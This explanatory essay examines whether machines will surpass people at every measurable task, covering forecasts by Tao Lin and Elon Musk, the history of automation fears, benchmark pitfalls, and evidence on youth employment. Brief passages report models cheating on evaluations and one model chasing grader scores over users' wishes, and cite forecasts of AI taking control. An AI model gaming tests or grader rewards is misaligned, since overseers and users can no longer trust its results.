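# If machines surpass people on every measurable task: work, livelihood, power and purpose

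## What the fear says and where it came from

The fear of human irrelevance is the expectation that machines will outperform people at every measurable task and that people will have no role left. It grew out of an older worry about technological unemployment, the loss of jobs to new machines. That worry mostly concerned particular trades. A weaver who lost his living to the power loom could in principle take up something else, and people argued about how long the change would take and who should support him in the meantime. Artificial intelligence (AI) has widened the fear because the same systems now improve at many kinds of work at once, and changing trades doesn't help a worker if machines can do the new job too.

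### The statements of 2026

According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns*, the non-profit Palisade Research published an interview on 15 November 2026 with Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Palisade studies how AI might escape human control and wants to curb the development of systems more capable than people, according to Ámbito's *“Muy probable”: un investigador de Anthropic anticipó un futuro sin trabajo*. Lin thought it very likely that nearly everyone on Earth would become "permanently unemployable" and live on government welfare. Indulgexpress' *Will humans become permanently unemployable?* quotes his account of how this would happen: everyone loses their present job and moves briefly to a different occupation, and some time later people are out of work for good, "having no hope of ever finding employment again".

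Lin expects "broadly superhuman AI", which he defined as AI "as good as or better than the best expert at almost every field", in about 1.3 years, or around the end of 2027, but he gave no date for mass unemployment. Exame's *Quase ninguém terá emprego no futuro, prevê pesquisador da dona do Claude* (2026) reports that he rejected the idea when the interviewer asked whether jobs would be gone within 15 months. He said companies must learn to build good robots and then manufacture billions of them before they can replace physical workers everywhere. Exame adds that the forecast is Lin's own, and neither a research result nor a position of his employer.

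Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had made a broader claim in July 2026, in a 90-minute interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist. He said that within ten years a system of AI and robots would be able to do every job, mental or physical, much better than any human. *If Elon Musk is right and AI makes jobs extinct* (Robertson, 2026) starts from this claim. Musk allowed one possible exception, being human, according to Népszava's *Elon Musk*. The Economist's own article, which Hindustan Times carries in India as *Elon Musk’s vision of the future*, reports his prediction that work will become "optional". He suggested that without jobs, large-scale redistribution may be needed to create a "universal high income", and he argued that governments should send people cheques. "Money won't matter in 2036", he told Minton Beddoes, according to a transcript on the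 site Cockatoo.

So the two men agree about work but differ about what follows. Lin expects dependence without hope of a job and Musk expects plenty, though neither predicts that people will starve. Their views on control are closer than their tones suggest. According to The Economist's summary of its clip, reproduced in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), Musk thinks humans will no longer be in control in ten years. The Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'* reports that Lin put the chance that AI eventually removes humanity "from the equation" at around 20 per cent, and compared one version of that outcome to the film *WALL-E*, where people are alive and in some sense content but run nothing.

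Both speakers have interests at stake. Musk's companies make the robots and the AI, and The Economist remarked that his optimism conveniently serves him. Lin's interview came out four days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and in *AI will be able to defeat you, personally, very soon*, the technology writer Werdmuller (2026) treated such talk as a good way to make a product look powerful. The suspicion about timing is fair, but it fits Lin poorly because he also used the interview to ask AI companies to cut their research to about a quarter of its present pace. Others in the industry share his concern. An interviewer for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, put it to the writer Jasmine Sun that the laboratory researchers she talks to speak of a "permanent underclass" and have no real solution to it.

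### The chain of claims

Put in order, the fear runs as follows.

1. Machines outperform people on every task that anyone can measure.
2. Employers and customers therefore stop paying for human work.
3. People without wages cannot get food and shelter.
4. People whom nobody needs as workers, taxpayers or soldiers lose their hold on government.
5. People with nothing to contribute lose their sense of purpose.

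Each step in this argument can fail separately. A machine might beat people on every test but be too scarce or too expensive to put into every job, in which case the first claim would be true and the second false. Jobs are also harder to automate than tasks, as Google's James Manyika said in a Platformer interview series. In *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, part of the same series, the economist Kathryn Anne Edwards doubts that AI will create a class of permanently idle Americans.

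The second claim can also come true without the first. Werdmuller replies to Lin that a machine can take a worker's job without being better at it, as long as it is good enough and cheap enough for someone to decide that the replacement is profitable. He cites the newspaper publisher McClatchy's treatment of its newsrooms as an example. So even where people still outperform machines on a benchmark, their wages may not be safe.

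The step from lost wages to lost food holds only if wages are a person's only claim on what others produce. Pensions, savings, shares and benefits are claims too. Lin assumes that the state will provide one, and Musk argues that it should. Such a claim might not buy enough. Hans Moravec and Bill Joy, two technologists, feared that robot industries would bid up the price of land and energy. The state also keeps paying only as long as somebody makes it pay. The third and fourth links therefore depend on each other, because people who had lost their political power could not vote themselves an income and would have to hope for one.

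Of the five problems, purpose depends least on the others. Musk himself raised the question of "how do you find meaning if the robots can do everything" at an investment conference in November 2025, according to The Singju Post's transcript. That question would remain even if every earlier problem had a solution, and it might have a good answer even if none of them did.

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "relevance", which has three meanings. People are economically relevant if they have a role that others have reason to pay for, politically relevant if those who govern have reason to take them into account, and personally relevant if other people, or they themselves, have reason to value what they do and are. A retired nurse of eighty who looks after her grandson in the afternoons is no longer economically relevant, because no hospital would hire her. She is still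 politically relevant, because she votes and candidates who want to cut her pension think twice. She is also personally relevant, because to her grandson nobody could replace her. Read strictly, Lin's forecast is only about economic relevance.

### The economic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means technology that can do all economically valuable work, including physical work, given enough computing power. A program that plans a plumbing job perfectly but cannot fit the pipe is not AGI under this definition. Many writers use a weaker one. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) requires only the ability to do any cognitive task a human can, and the plumbing program might well meet that requirement. Lin's "broadly superhuman AI" is also closer to the cognitive definition, which is why he can date it to 2027 and still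 expect plumbers to be working afterwards.

Compute is the computing power available to run AI systems. If a data centre can run 10,000 copies of a model at once and 1,000 of them are preparing tax returns, 9,000 are left for everything else.

A bakery can illustrate the remaining terms. A machine that bakes 200 loaves an hour has an absolute advantage over a baker who bakes 20, because it makes more of the same thing in the same time. A worker's marginal product is the extra output from adding that worker. If four bakers make 80 loaves an hour and a fifth raises the total to 92, the fifth baker's marginal product is 12 loaves an hour. If the bakery earns £1 on each loaf after paying for flour and fuel, it will pay a fifth baker up to £12 an hour, and in a competitive market the wage of all five settles at £12.

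The labour share is the fraction of total income that goes to human work. Here the bakers receive 5 × £12 = £60 of the £92 total, a share of about 65 per cent. The subsistence wage is the lowest wage that buys the food, shelter and other goods a person needs to live. If those cost £48 a day and the working day is eight hours, the subsistence wage is £6 an hour.

If machine-made bread pushes the bakery's margin down to 40p a loaf, the fifth baker still adds 12 loaves, but they are worth only £4.80. Someone may well hire him at that wage, but he cannot live on it. If the same machines also cut the cost of necessities to £32 a day, the subsistence wage falls to £4 and he can. Whether there will be jobs is therefore a separate question from whether people can live on what they pay, which depends on the prices of food and housing as much as on the wage.

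### Earlier versions

Samuel Butler, then a young sheep farmer in New Zealand and later a novelist, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863. He argued that machines were evolving faster than animals or plants and that people were spending more and more of their lives tending them, so machines would gradually gain supremacy without a battle. People would end up in the position of horses and dogs. Butler thought they would be quite comfortable there, because machines would still need people to feed and repair them and so would have reason to treat them kindly. He closed, with some irony, by calling for the destruction of every machine. Machines multiplied instead, and people went on owning and directing them. Butler's reason for expecting kind treatment has held up least well, because the modern fear is about machines that no longer need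 anyone to look after them.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician and a founder of computer science, took up Butler's theme in a talk in Manchester in 1951. He said that once machines had started to think, it would not take them long "to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He was less worried about jobs. He thought intellectuals would oppose the machines for fear of losing their posts, but would probably be wrong, because there would be plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. So he accepted the first link, doubted the second and accepted the fourth. He also came close to the fifth in a BBC broadcast that year, when he said that people would feel greatly humbled as a species even if they kept the power to switch the machines off. He expected the danger, if it came at all, within the next thousand years.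 In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, explained how machines might pull ahead. He argued that a machine that surpassed people in all intellectual activities could design better machines, so the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worried about wages. He wrote in *Cybernetics* (1948) that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm and the next would devalue the human brain, at least for simpler and more routine decisions. Once that happened, the average person would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy". In terms of the bakery example, the marginal product of ordinary work would fall to nearly nothing. Wiener wrote to the head of the American car workers' union to warn him, and in 1950 he predicted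 unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s look like a joke. He expected the new machines to become established in ten to twenty years. Factories did automate over that period, but American unemployment was about 3.5 per cent in 1969, near the end of it.

Wiener's alarm was one of a long series. English textile workers broke machines in the 1810s, and in 1821 the economist David Ricardo reversed his earlier view and conceded that machinery could harm workers as a class. Hand-loom weavers did lose their trade. By the 1870s, however, British wages had been rising for long enough that the general debate had died down. It returned around 1930, when John Maynard Keynes popularised the phrase "technological unemployment" for what he thought was a temporary problem, and again in the 1960s. The historian Gregory Woirol found that the two later debates took similar courses in the United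 States: unemployment rose, the public became alarmed, and the argument faded unresolved when a war reduced unemployment. In 1964 a group of activists and academics told President Johnson that automation was breaking the link between jobs and income and that the country needed a guaranteed income. A federal commission answered two years later that technology eliminates jobs but not work.

The commission has been right so far, since predictions of the end of work have failed for two centuries. It is less clear how much this record counts against Lin's forecast. In every episode, machines took over some tasks, and the displaced workers, or more often their children, moved to the tasks that remained. Wiener's average worker did find something to sell after 1950, much of it in offices, schools, shops and hospitals, where no machine of the time could do the job. Lin's forecast is different, as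 Exame observes, because machines would be able to do the remaining jobs too. The past failures are therefore rather weak evidence about machines that could do all of the work, though they are good evidence about machines that do part of it.

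## What it means for machines to beat people on a metric

Whether machines outperform people on every measurable task depends on several choices by whoever sets the test, and different choices can lead to opposite answers about the same machine.

### How to compare a machine with a person

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the tester starts by choosing the tasks. ARC Prize, a foundation that sets puzzles for AI systems, looks for puzzles that are easy for people and hard for machines. Most benchmarks in mathematics and programming use problems whose answers a computer can check. These tend to suit machines, because developers can train a model by repeatedly giving it such problems and rewarding correct answers.

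The human baseline might be an average person, an expert or the best in the world. For the second ARC puzzle set, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a study in which between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and each puzzle in the final set was solved by at least two of them. The claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of these puzzles therefore refers to the group, and a single person might well score lower. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead timed people with relevant expertise.

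The tester also needs a scoring rule. Many tests count only right and wrong answers, and some give partial credit. ARC-AGI-3, the newest ARC set, consists of small games. According to the software company MindStudio, it scores players on how efficiently they act compared with a human, so a model can finish a game and still lose marks.

Limits on time and money can also differ between people and machines. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that in METR's tests, the human experts had eight hours and earned extra for speed or success, while the models had no time limit.

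An invented example shows how much these choices matter. A company has 100 contracts, each with one hidden error. A clerk finds 60 of the errors and charges £10 a contract. An experienced solicitor finds 85 at £40 a contract, and the best contract lawyer in the country finds 95 at £400. The machine has two settings, one that finds 70 errors for £1 of computing a contract and one that finds 90 for £100.

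If cost doesn't matter, the machine beats the clerk and the solicitor but loses to the best lawyer. If the company will spend at most £40 a contract, the machine has to run on its cheap setting, and the solicitor wins by 85 to 70. At a limit of £10, the company can't afford the solicitor either, and the machine beats the clerk by 70 to 60. The winner changes twice as the spending limit falls, although neither the people nor the machine got better or worse at reading contracts.

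### Where machines stood at the end of 2026

Machines have advanced furthest in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, which studies AI progress. The best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems when the set launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98 per cent for the company's new flagship model. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a tracker that draws on Epoch's data, lists another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at 100 per cent later that month.

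*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) set a harder test with 68 mathematical conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026. Each model had $300 per problem and had to produce a proof that a computer could verify. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3 per cent. That is far below 98 per cent, but the human score on the same list was zero because it included only open problems. In a much larger claim from November, thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. If the proof holds up, it goes beyond what the best human mathematicians had managed, though it was the joint work of a person and a machine.

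ARC-AGI-3 is a different kind of test, made up of games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. The best models scored below 1 per cent in March 2026. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two results for the same model because the foundation ran it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and stores its work. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness for about $26,000. On the Provider Adapter it scored 99.9 per cent for $18,817, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came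 from a harness, not the model*.

The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. It scored 70.3 per cent on the Standard harness and 100 per cent on the adapter, at a cost of $4,100 for the latter, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The Standard figure is better for ranking companies' models, because every model gets the same equipment. The adapter figure seems more relevant for a comparison with people, because a human player remembers the last level without writing notes, and an employer would use whichever set-up worked best.

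Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, was meant to stay hard for years. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists it as a legacy test, and the firm's current index uses a version called HLE-Diamond. A single model can also perform unevenly across tests. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that the model came last on the exam in the same tables OpenAI used to advertise its near-perfect scores on other tests.

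thezvi's roundup reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 82 per cent on a test of operating a web browser. OpenAI has also begun to grade errands such as making a budget or finding a kindergarten. Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports 80 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on these errands, against 49.3 per cent for GPT-5.2 from December 2025. These scores are marked against a list of requirements and do not measure how well a person would have done.

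METR's time horizons measure models against people. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) defined the 50 per cent horizon as the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with 50 per cent success. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes in early 2025. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours a year later, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR then gave Claude Mythos Preview at least 16 hours and warned that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its tasks.

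The tasks a model can complete get shorter as the required success rate rises. At 80 per cent success, Mythos Preview manages tasks of about four hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. That figure is relevant to an employer who needs work to be right four times in five, and many employers need higher reliability.

The horizons are rough estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the rate of doubling hardly changed under different assumptions about how long tasks take people, but that a systematic error in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.6's horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for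 models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

The evidence on physical work is thinner. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate. If that rate applies to each part, the robot makes 40 mistakes in every thousand, but we can't tell whether it outperforms the people on the same line without knowing their error rate. On Ember-0, a robotics benchmark, thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41 per cent, about double the previous best of 20. That is fast progress from a low level, but robots are still far behind where models are in mathematics.

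### Why a high score can overstate ability

A model may have seen the questions before. SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair faults in real software, was for some time the standard test of programming. In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also found that, of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability. Seeing problems in training raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so it is hard to say whether a given score was too high or too low.

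Prior access does not always help. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, which made people suspicious of its results. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of those it could not. The sample is small, but it does not support the suspicion. Prior exposure seems to matter more in computer security. When testers rebuilt a benchmark without historical vulnerabilities, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 100 per cent to 39, according to noze.

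Models also cheat on tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says automated monitoring caught many cases of GPT-5 cheating during an evaluation. In thezvi's view, GPT-6.2 Astra tends to pursue whatever an AI grader will score highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Companies can also make their own models look better by choosing the comparison. OpenAI claimed a lead over Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) noted that OpenAI's score covered all 122 tasks while Claude's covered 113.

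A model can pass a test without cheating and still fall short of what the work requires. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor quality or broken conventions. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do at work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of Epoch's own capability index.

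Companies' records of their own research support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents, models that carry out multi-step jobs on their own, completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours. That suggests a 50 per cent horizon of around two or three hours, far below METR's figures. Naam calculates that agents' success rate is already down to 80 per cent on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

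Part of this gap comes from the human baseline. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and someone who knows the particular field may work up to ten times faster. Naam finds gaps of 33 and 41 times, which are too large for that difference in speed to explain. But he compares the company data with horizons that he extrapolates from a general capability index, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its exact size. OpenAI's success rates are also climbing quickly. For tasks of two to four hours, the rate was 23 per cent in March and had doubled by October.

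*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports the most direct test of judgement. The team gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected the results of both projects. The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Two projects are a small sample, and researchers may favour the approach they took themselves.

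METR has since found much the same with different judges. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. On tasks with checkable answers, models kept improving at the same exponential pace. So experts still do better than models at deciding what is worth doing, at least in the experts' own judgment.

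### Why a low score can understate it

In July GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, although it had already settled a longstanding conjecture in mathematics. The low score was due to the test harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score tripled once the harness let it keep its reasoning and condense its history. The harness also affected GPT-6 Astra's results. With reasoning switched off, it scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter, far above its best result on the Standard harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims an even larger jump for Claude Opus 5, from 30.16 per cent, but Strands makes the harness it was testing.

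The marking can also be wrong. In January 2026 Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems, one of them in its own grader, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that models had answered one problem correctly without getting credit. METR's method contains a subtler error. It bases a task's length on the times of the people who finished it and ignores those who gave up. If five experts try a task and only three succeed, in six hours each, it is recorded as a six-hour task even though two of them failed. ErnestScribbler found that counting the failures raises models' time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

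Low scores also go out of date. When GPT-5 was current, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* estimated that all the models then available would solve less than 70 per cent of the benchmark, even with repeated runs. That may have been right about those models, but it was little help in predicting how the next ones would score.

### What nobody has measured and what nobody can

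Many gaps in the evidence exist only because no one has built the test yet. METR's tasks are self-contained, for example, while a project that takes a person several months usually involves colleagues and a manager who changes her mind. Someone could measure how well a machine works under those conditions. OpenAI's test of errands shows how such gaps can be closed. The company surveyed around 4,000 people about what they wanted help with, and about 100 users then wrote tasks and rules for grading them. The subjects include caring for a loved one, which few people would have called measurable. GPT-6 Astra scored 90.4 per cent on one such task, drawing up a meal plan for a parent with diabetes.

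The score measures only the meal plan, though. Even a high score doesn't show whether the parent would rather have had the plan from her son. Performance is only part of some roles, which also require a particular relationship or standing. If a woman's friend of thirty years moves abroad, a machine might answer her messages faster than the friend does and give wiser advice, and a researcher could measure both. But better test results would not make the machine the person who was at her wedding. The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the word "superhuman" on related grounds.

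Accountability is similar, though less fixed. Machines cannot take over this role by scoring higher, but people could still lose it through a change in the law. A surgeon who makes a serious mistake can lose her licence and face a court. A machine may make fewer mistakes, but no error rate makes it answerable for them. Legislators decide who is answerable, and they could make the manufacturer solely responsible.

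### Could anyone confirm the claim?

Taken literally, the claim that machines beat people on every metric cannot be proved, because it covers tests that nobody has written. It is also easy to refute, since anyone could write a quiz about private memories, such as the songs their late father sang in the car, and outscore every machine. But doing so would not reassure anyone about their job.

To be useful, the claim must specify the tasks, the baseline, the cost limit and the date. For example, it could be that by 2030 machines will do every task on an official list of occupations better than the median person in that occupation, for less than that person's wage. Evidence could count for or against this version. It would be supported if people kept inventing tests on which experts beat machines, and machines kept overtaking the experts within months, as happened with ARC-AGI-3 between March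 and November.

Confirming that machines had surpassed people would still become harder as the machines improved. Suppose METR wanted 30 tasks that each take a month, with three experts attempting each one. That would take 90 months of skilled work, or seven and a half years, before METR tested any model. According to Cotra, METR already has to estimate human times, instead of measuring them, more often for long tasks than for shorter ones. Where no computer can check the answer, the test also needs a judge who can recognise work better than his own, and a low mark might reflect the judge's limits.

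Another problem, raised in *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), is that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not how much better, because a point on the scale does not always represent the same amount of ability. This is a serious objection to claims about how fast AI is improving, but it matters less for the claim that machines beat people, which requires only a ranking.

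### When experts expect it

In the survey that comes closest to asking about all occupations, Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 and described the same prospect in two ways. They asked one group when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. They asked the other group the same question about every *occupation*, and the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task. The 69-year gap suggests that the answers depended a good deal on the wording.

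In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts about AGI, which it defined as AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100 and, if so, put the date at 2050. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, said 2047. In July, the forecast date for the "first general AI system" on the forecasting site Metaculus was October 2032, but a system needs only a handful of abilities to qualify, including passing a long conversation test and assembling a model car.

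Some people close to the laboratories expect far less time. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, in which AI rapidly improves AI. It also quotes Cotra saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. These are the views of individuals in what Mother Jones calls a small world, and they depend on whether AI is already speeding up its own development. A METR study of Anthropic in November concluded that progress there was roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI. Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

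The record of recent forecasts gives some reason to move the survey dates earlier. In January Cotra's median guess for the longest 50 per cent horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and by early March she thought that much too conservative. The Forecasting Research Institute has also said that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress. But these underestimates concern software and other work at a computer. The 2050 date leaves out roofers and plumbers, so a date for every occupation would also require a forecast for robots.

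## What has happened to jobs so far

Millions of people already have jobs that AI can partly do, so labour-market data can show whether employers have begun to stop paying for human work, which is the second link in the chain.

### From a capable machine to a lost job

A machine that can do a task can reduce employment only after an employer adopts it, reorganises the work around it, and gets more output from each worker as a result. Whether the employer then needs fewer workers depends on how much more customers buy. If it needs fewer, it can dismiss people or hire less.

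Suppose a translation agency employs ten translators who each finish 20 documents a week, or 200 in total. It buys an AI system that writes first drafts for the translators to check, and each now finishes 25. If customers still want 200 documents, the agency needs only eight translators. If it lowers its prices and orders rise to 250, it needs all ten, and at 300 it needs twelve. Even if orders stay at 200, the agency may not have to dismiss anyone, because two translators might retire that year and not be replaced. Two graduates who would have been hired then miss out on jobs, but layoff counts don't include them.

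The process can stall at any of these points. Many firms haven't adopted AI. In September 2023, 3.7 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used it, according to Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment*. By late 2026 the share was 25 per cent, and above 60 per cent in computing and publishing, according to Goldman Sachs figures reported in UA.News' *Банк Goldman Sachs оцінив перевищення тренду зайнятості на дата-центрах у 319 тис*.

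Reorganising the work is often harder than buying the software. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) describes 66 interviews that Anthropic's economists held with staff at 58 American firms, from dental practices to hauliers. Automation ordered by management often stalled because the firm needed its experts to build the system, and they were reluctant to build their own replacement. Some of the AI software firms bought was out of date within months. Elsewhere workers saved time without telling anyone, and one manager complained that his staff spent the ten hours a week they gained walking their dogs. When workers use the saved time this way, AI doesn't raise the firm's output.

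A large gain in one task can also lead to a smaller gain in what reaches customers. Suppose a software team spends 40 of every 100 working hours on code. If AI doubles its coding speed, the same job takes 80 hours instead of 100. The team can then release only 25 per cent more software, because deciding what to build, testing it and getting it approved take as long as before. Customers may not want that much more software.

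Demand can also grow enough to protect jobs. A survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that employers using AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff as to have cut it, according to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023*. Eleven per cent had cut staff over the previous year, and only a fraction of those named AI as a major reason. However, growing firms may simply be quicker to buy new technology, which weakens this evidence.

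When firms need fewer people, they mostly seem to cut hiring rather than lay people off. Of the 58 firms in Anthropic's interviews, two had abolished a job and put someone out of work, while two-thirds said they were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI. Nine had cut back on contractors, and one financial company had dropped well over a hundred contractors abroad. Ten firms had hired people because of AI, mostly to install and support it. All 58 were Anthropic's customers and were not a random sample, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

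An experiment in Germany suggests that entry-level jobs made up of routine tasks are most at risk. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) asked managers at 1,435 firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity in entry-level work. Half of the managers, chosen at random, read about routine tasks such as data maintenance. The others read about tasks that required judgement, such as preparing individual recommendations. On a five-point scale, managers were 0.54 points less willing to use AI in place of a new employee when the tasks required judgement. The scenario was hypothetical, but managers were also asked about their own firms. On average, they expected AI to reduce hiring of both beginners and experienced staff over the next two years, and of beginners more. Rost and Stephany had predicted that hiring of experienced staff would rise.

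### The gap among young workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provide the best-known evidence of such a hiring slowdown in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford study first published in 2025 and updated in August 2026. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other employers. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms present in ADP's records continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how far language models could take over an occupation's tasks. Software development scores high and construction labour low.

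Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations at the start, there were 89 at the end, 19 per cent fewer than the 110 there would have been if employment had grown as it did elsewhere. In July 2025 the shortfall was 15 per cent.

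Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by 6 per cent, and by 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no sign of widespread job losses. Firms hired fewer young people for exposed work, as the translation agency did when it left two posts empty, but young people already in that work did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before.

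The team also used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly hand whole tasks to Claude, and was flat or rising in those where users mainly get help with their own work. This pattern is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump in office hiring would not obviously produce it.

The paper presents its findings as descriptive and does not claim that AI caused the gap. In a regression on firms observed since 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the difference to 9 points, with a wide margin of error. The adjustment makes sense if demand for graduates fell for reasons unrelated to AI, but it may also remove part of AI's effect,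 because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that people acquire at university. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic.

Government records show a similar decline. *You’re (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compared industries within each American state. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Hiring began to fall immediately after the release, which is hard to attribute to AI because hardly any firms were using it in the first year.

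### Remote work as a rival explanation

Work that AI can do on a screen can usually be done from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) found a rank correlation of 0.77 between occupations' exposure to AI and their exposure to remote work, where 1 would mean that both measures put occupations in the same order. A study that measures only AI exposure may therefore attribute the effects of remote work to AI. Remote work could plausibly hurt beginners because they learn more slowly away from colleagues and are harder to supervise. A firm that expects to spend more on training a junior and get less back will tend to hire someone with experience.

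Lambert and Schindler tested this on 243 million new hires, taken from online résumés, and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they looked at AI exposure alone, much higher exposure (by two standard deviations) was associated with a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were juniors. Remote-work exposure alone gave about the same result. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

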